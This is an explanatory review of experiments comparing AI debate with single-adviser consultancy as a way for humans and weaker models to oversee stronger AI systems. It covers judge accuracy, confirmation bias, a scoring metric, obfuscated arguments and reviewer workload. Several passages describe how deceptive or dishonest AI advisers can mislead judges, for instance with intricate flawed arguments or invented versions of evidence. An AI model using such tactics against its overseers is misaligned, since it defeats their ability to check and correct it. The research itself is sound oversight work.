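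Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. If this holds in training, rewarding a model for winning debates would do less harm than rewarding it for getting a one-sided justification approved.

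Both experiments hid the story from the judge, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing out evidence the judge could not see. In their 2024 paper *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate had a much smaller advantage when the judge could see all the material. When the AI chose its own side, debate was not consistently better than consultancy overall. Judges did better with debate if the AI had chosen the wrong side, but worse if it had chosen the right one.

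### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer often has an opinion to defend, unlike someone judging a story she has never read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either one consultant or two debaters. In both setups, GPT-4o had reference sources to cite. The results cover 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions.

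| | Consultancy: right before → after | Debate: right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate's advantage among sceptics was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49% of those judgments were still right at the end. Judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy after consultancy. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. After debate, it was 0.231.

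*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on subjects about which most people have only weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the debate condition (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy condition.

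| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Started right and ended wrong | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Started wrong and ended right | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Average confidence, before → after | 57% → 73% | 58% → 68% |

Debate did better than consultancy because far fewer people gave up a right answer. It corrected wrong answers no more often. Consultancy raised people's confidence more but did not make them more accurate.

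The debate group started below 50% accuracy, which makes its gain less impressive. If the same number of people had changed their answers at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 46%. People who started with a false belief about the general subject improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, but most still chose the wrong statement after the debate.

When the researchers grouped participants in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. They formed these groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. An organisation using this method would need three reviewers for every case.

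The debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

### When the judge knows the AI's answer

An overseer usually knows which answer the AI prefers and that the AI is usually right. This can cause *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

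In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. The model's own answer was right for three of the four questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which resembles a single round of debate.

People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who read neither, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by always accepting its answers. But in an exploratory comparison, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who read neither when the model was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right.

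Study 2 tested help with research instead of opposing arguments. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. The list did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people, who researched without AI help, were also right 73% of the time.

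The most worrying result is that participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. This happened even in a second wave that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. The online sources may also have been misleading on those questions, and the ten people who worked without AI help are too few to rule that out.

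If confirmation bias is the cause, debate may work less well in practice than in experiments that assign the sides, because the judge in those experiments doesn't know which answer the AI would have given. In practice, the engineer knows that the agent wants to delete the column before a rival AI responds. Recchia and colleagues warn that even guessing the AI's answer could bias a judge.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

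Most of the evidence for debate comes from comparisons with consultants who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that these comparisons show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Letting the consultant choose its side creates the opposite problem. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it writes will also be right 90% of the time, without providing any oversight.

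They propose measuring how much an adviser gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the right answer after an adviser has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after an adviser has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score, which is the difference between their natural logarithms, is about 0.29. If the score is zero, an adviser trained to win approval gains nothing by being right. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. They do add up to 1 in a debate between identical debaters who write at the same time, because the judge reads the same text whichever side is being scored.

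The published results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough calculation, with acceptance rates in place of probabilities:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 63% | 30% |
| Agent score difference | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Approval threshold (c) | −0.66 | 0 |

These figures don't depend on how often the consultant was wrong, which partly resolves the objection. With debate, judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they were no longer lenient, as they were with a single adviser. The threshold in a debate is zero by design, because accepting one side means rejecting the other.

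But debate also made judges reject more right answers, so its value in practice depends on how often the AI adviser is wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and judges' acceptance rates stay the same, debate leads to fewer mistakes only when the adviser is wrong more than about 30% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, debate is better once the adviser is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

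Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and some of the advisers using a calculator. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer alone, which suggests that the conversation made this judge easier to mislead. The test was small and, like most debate experiments, used models told to argue for wrong answers, whereas models that deceive without instructions may be better at misleading a judge.

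### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison by not forcing any model to defend a wrong answer. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a critic then stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

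The researchers tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge. In three of them, the critic reduced the false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about the same share of right solutions. The judge in those pairs therefore got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The baseline was open consultancy, so the earlier objection doesn't apply.

In the other two pairs, debate had no detectable effect. Their critics were no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges often stopped checking the solutions themselves. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the small open model gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases when judging without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Otherwise it mostly summarised what the two sides had written. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the weak critics or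 the lack of checking mattered more.

In the three pairs that benefited, one critique was enough: removing all later replies left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases. In this format, the engineer would read the agent's proposal and a single independent objection. The experiment did not test this format on people.

### Arguments too intricate to judge

Debate works only if the rival can show the judge the flaw. Suppose the agent writes a 300-step argument that no job can reach the column, and one step is wrong. The rival may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step fails. The engineer judging the debate must then weigh a long, orderly argument against a vague doubt. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

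Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may lead to arguments too complex for the judge to understand. They hope the judge would then at least report being unsure. But in their experiment, judges were overconfident precisely when they felt 90–100% sure. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different form of debate to reduce the problem, but this work is theoretical.

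Verified quotations kept the arguments manageable in the story experiments. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The equivalent for the database is for both systems to attach searches that the engineer can run. If the rival system finds the tax report, it can then settle the matter with one line of code, however long the agent's argument is.

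### Errors that both sides share

Two copies of a model are likely to have the same blind spots. If neither searches the scheduled jobs, a debate about the column will cover backup times and query logs, and the engineer will never hear of the tax report. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing objections to right ones. If a critic misses 60 of an agent's 100 errors, a judge who relies on it can catch at most 40. The critic's agreement might also make the other 60 look safer, though the experiment did not test this on people.

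Neither cooperation nor debate helps much when both advisers start from the same mistake. Experiments that assign opposing answers do not test this case, because one of the two answers is always right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the same gap. Two advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement in front of an AI judge, and this beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, but the main comparison included only questions on which exactly one adviser was right.

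As with AI judges, a rival built on a different model should share fewer of the agent's errors. An organisation could measure this before using the rival by counting how many of the agent's known mistakes it detects.

### Reading time and workload

A debate takes much longer to read than the agent's two sentences. Khan and colleagues limited transcripts to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues allowed up to 600. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word debate takes two and a half minutes to read, so forty would take 100 minutes. That is all the time the engineer has left after reading the proposals, so she could not run any searches. The interactive sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each, so forty would take more than seven hours. A single 50-word objection to each request would add only about eight minutes.

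Debate can still save time compared with questioning one adviser. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates between people ended after 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies after 4.0. Each debate round contained more text, however, so total reading fell by only about a tenth.

None of these studies varied the number of cases or the time available, so they don't show how well debate works for a busy overseer. The closest evidence comes from the debates run by Michael and colleagues. In a third of the judges' mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the other debater could reply. An engineer with forty requests would be under more pressure to stop early.
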